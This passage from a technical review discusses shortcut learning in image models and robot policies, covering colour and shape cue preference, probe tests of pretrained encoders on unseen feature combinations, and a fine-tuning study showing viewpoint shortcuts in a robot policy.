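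This is probably because colour predicted every label in the dSprites training set but seldom identifies the object in a photograph. Results from other kinds of images support this explanation. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on five medical image datasets, removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of them. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on photographs or medical images.

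A colour preference on drawn shapes is poor evidence that a deployed model relies on colour. The pattern across domains fits the account in which predictivity and availability together determine which cue a model uses, but it doesn't test that account, because nobody set or measured the two separately in these images.

### People also choose one feature

*Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) compared how people and convolutional networks learned in an unfamiliar environment where several features were predictive. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those were more diagnostic. They also learned from only one of the predictive features.

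Neural networks are therefore not the only learners that rely on a single cue or prefer a less reliable one. Researchers can use human answers to check that both cues are visible, but not to determine which rule is correct, because the experimenter chooses the rule.

The same behaviour may have different causes in people and networks, though. Malhotra and colleagues raise the possibility that people favour shape because of how human vision and cognition are built, while networks favour it only if doing so helps on their training images. The human results are therefore not evidence that either the mechanism or the size of the effect carries over to deployed models.

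### Pretrained models on grids of shapes

A large pretrained model is trained on many more combinations than a network trained on six cells, but its data still leave many out. Uselis and colleagues (2025) looked at which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Most cells in their adjective-noun grid were empty, and they describe pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" as rare or missing.

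The paper gives no percentage for this grid, so we can't compare it with the coverage figures from shape experiments. Captions are also an imperfect record of what images contain, since someone who posts a photograph of a tiny seat may call it a seat. Some empty cells, such as "liquid bed", describe things that hardly exist. The grid supports the premise that huge collections leave gaps, but it doesn't show that a model fails in those gaps.

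Uselis and colleagues froze several pretrained networks and tested how well their features worked on new combinations of shapes, colours and other factors. The networks included a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP (2021) trained on images and captions, and DINOv2 (2023) trained on images alone.

One test assumed that the features were perfectly factored. Uselis and colleagues used two partners per value to calculate a vector for each colour, shape or other feature value, then used those vectors to classify new combinations. In each set of images, the best model scored above 90% on at least one factor, but accuracy varied by model and factor. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. On the MPI3D photographs, every model was nearly perfect on colour and worse on shape.

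In another test, they trained probes on some of the combinations and scored them on the rest. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe and a probe with two hidden layers on abstract flat shapes.

| Frozen network | Linear, 25% coverage | Hidden layers, 25% coverage | Linear, 93% coverage | Hidden layers, 93% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 59 | 55 | 79 | 82 |
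| CLIP, large vision transformer | 61 | 64 | 76 | 84 |
| DINOv2, large vision transformer | 68 | 70 | 86 | 95 |

Uselis and colleagues report that pretrained models consistently did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, though the advantage could be small at high coverage. The ResNet-50 scored 80.1% on these shapes when trained from scratch on 13 of 14 partners per value. The better probe on the ImageNet network scored 82%, and the better probe on DINOv2 scored 95%. These gaps are approximate because the from-scratch and probe experiments may not have paired the same factors.

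The effect of coverage is clearer. As with the frozen ResNet-50 described earlier, accuracy rose as the probe's training set became more varied, from 70% to 95% for DINOv2 with the larger probe. Many users freeze a pretrained encoder and train a small classifier on their own images. If those images pair each product with one background, the classifier can learn the background, however varied the encoder's training was. These results support the view that the mechanism's dependence on varied combinations carries over, but not that the size of the failure does, since it changed with the model, the factor and the probe.

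Uselis and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to newer encoders, including SigLIP, MetaCLIP2 and DINOv3, using dSprites, MPI3D and computer-rendered animals. They used the same R² measure of factored features as before. But first they discarded directions the probes didn't use and rescaled the rest, so that a few large directions couldn't dominate. The scores were 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

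The directions for different factors were also closer to right angles than in an untrained encoder, with average cosines of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the untrained encoder. Encoders with more factored features did better on unseen combinations. The same trend appeared when text descriptions replaced the trained probes, which is closer to how people use CLIP.

This is good evidence that factored features and successful recombination go together outside small networks. It doesn't show that one causes the other, because a better encoder could score higher on both. It also reveals little about shortcuts, because the probes were trained on a random 10% of all combinations, so no factor strongly predicted another. Most test images also differed from some training image in only one factor. If a combination has 20 such neighbours, a random 10% sample will miss all of them only about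 12% of the time. By the standards used earlier for dSprites, this is nearly an in-distribution test.

Kim and colleagues tested large encoders for cue preference. On the new images, three DINOv2 models and three models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, all favoured shape. On the 2018 images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models clearly preferred shape.

All these results concern encoders and the classifiers attached to them. A multimodal chat model passes an encoder's features to a language model, which may not use information that a probe can extract, or may correct a visual error using the rest of the conversation. We therefore can't infer from a probe's score on red triangles how such a model would answer. To evaluate a chat model, researchers need to test it directly with the recombined images and questions, and record its version and the date.

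### A shortcut in a pretrained robot policy

The closest match to the fully correlated shapes comes from robotics. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues studied networks that turn camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. They fine-tuned one of these networks, π0 (2024), which had already been trained on large collections of robot data. In the new demonstrations, which used a real robot arm, one object always appeared from camera viewpoint A and another always appeared from viewpoint B, and each object had its own instruction.

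The viewpoint and the instruction therefore both predicted the right movement, just as colour and shape both predict the label in the three-cell set. Xing and colleagues then gave the robot the instruction for one object while showing it the scene from the other object's viewpoint. People rated how strongly the robot tended to perform the task that went with the viewpoint, and the table lists this rating as the shortcut score, where 0 means not at all.

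| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Plus a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated views of each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object, E, never appeared in the failed test, but it connects the two halves of the training data. Viewpoint A is paired with object C and viewpoint B with object D, and both viewpoints are now also paired with E, so a path runs from A through E and B to D. The earlier proof about connected combinations doesn't cover a fine-tuned robot policy, but the repair follows the same pattern. The new demonstrations also increased the amount of training data, so a useful control would add the same number of demonstrations of E from only one viewpoint.

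Xing and colleagues varied the data more systematically in simulation. Shortcuts generally weakened when each half of the data contained more viewpoints, or when the viewpoints in the two halves were closer together. But one policy's success on new pairings fell to zero when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving every task its own. The task could then be identified from the viewpoint alone, just as one feature identifies the other in a shape grid where each value has only one partner.

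They also give a formula for the link between task and viewpoint when the two halves share neither. If C is the sum of the entropies (the variety in bits) of task and viewpoint within each half, the normalised mutual information is

4 / (C + 4).

With one task and one viewpoint in each half, C is 0 and the result is 1, a perfect correlation. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each half, C is 8 and the result drops to 0.33. The normalisation causes part of this drop. The viewpoint still carries exactly 1 bit of information about the task, because it identifies the half the task came from and so narrows eight tasks to four. More variety within each half makes the shortcut less complete, but only overlap between the halves removes it.

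Real robot data look much like this. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes, combines many smaller sets from different laboratories. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of these sets and found that their images hardly overlapped. When they told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs in only one of the smaller sets. Xing and colleagues blame the fragmented data but acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify which correlations the policies had learned.

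The fine-tuning experiment strongly supports the idea that the mechanism seen with synthetic shapes also operates in large pretrained models, because the experimenters introduced the correlation while fine-tuning such a model, saw the shortcut, and then removed it by changing the pairings. It doesn't support the assumption that the effect is the same size, since Xing and colleagues deliberately used different settings for different policies and warn against comparing the policies' scores directly.

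Someone evaluating a deployed image model can run the same kind of check by tabulating which objects appear with which backgrounds and viewpoints in its fine-tuning data. They can then photograph some of the missing pairings to test the model on new combinations from its own domain.
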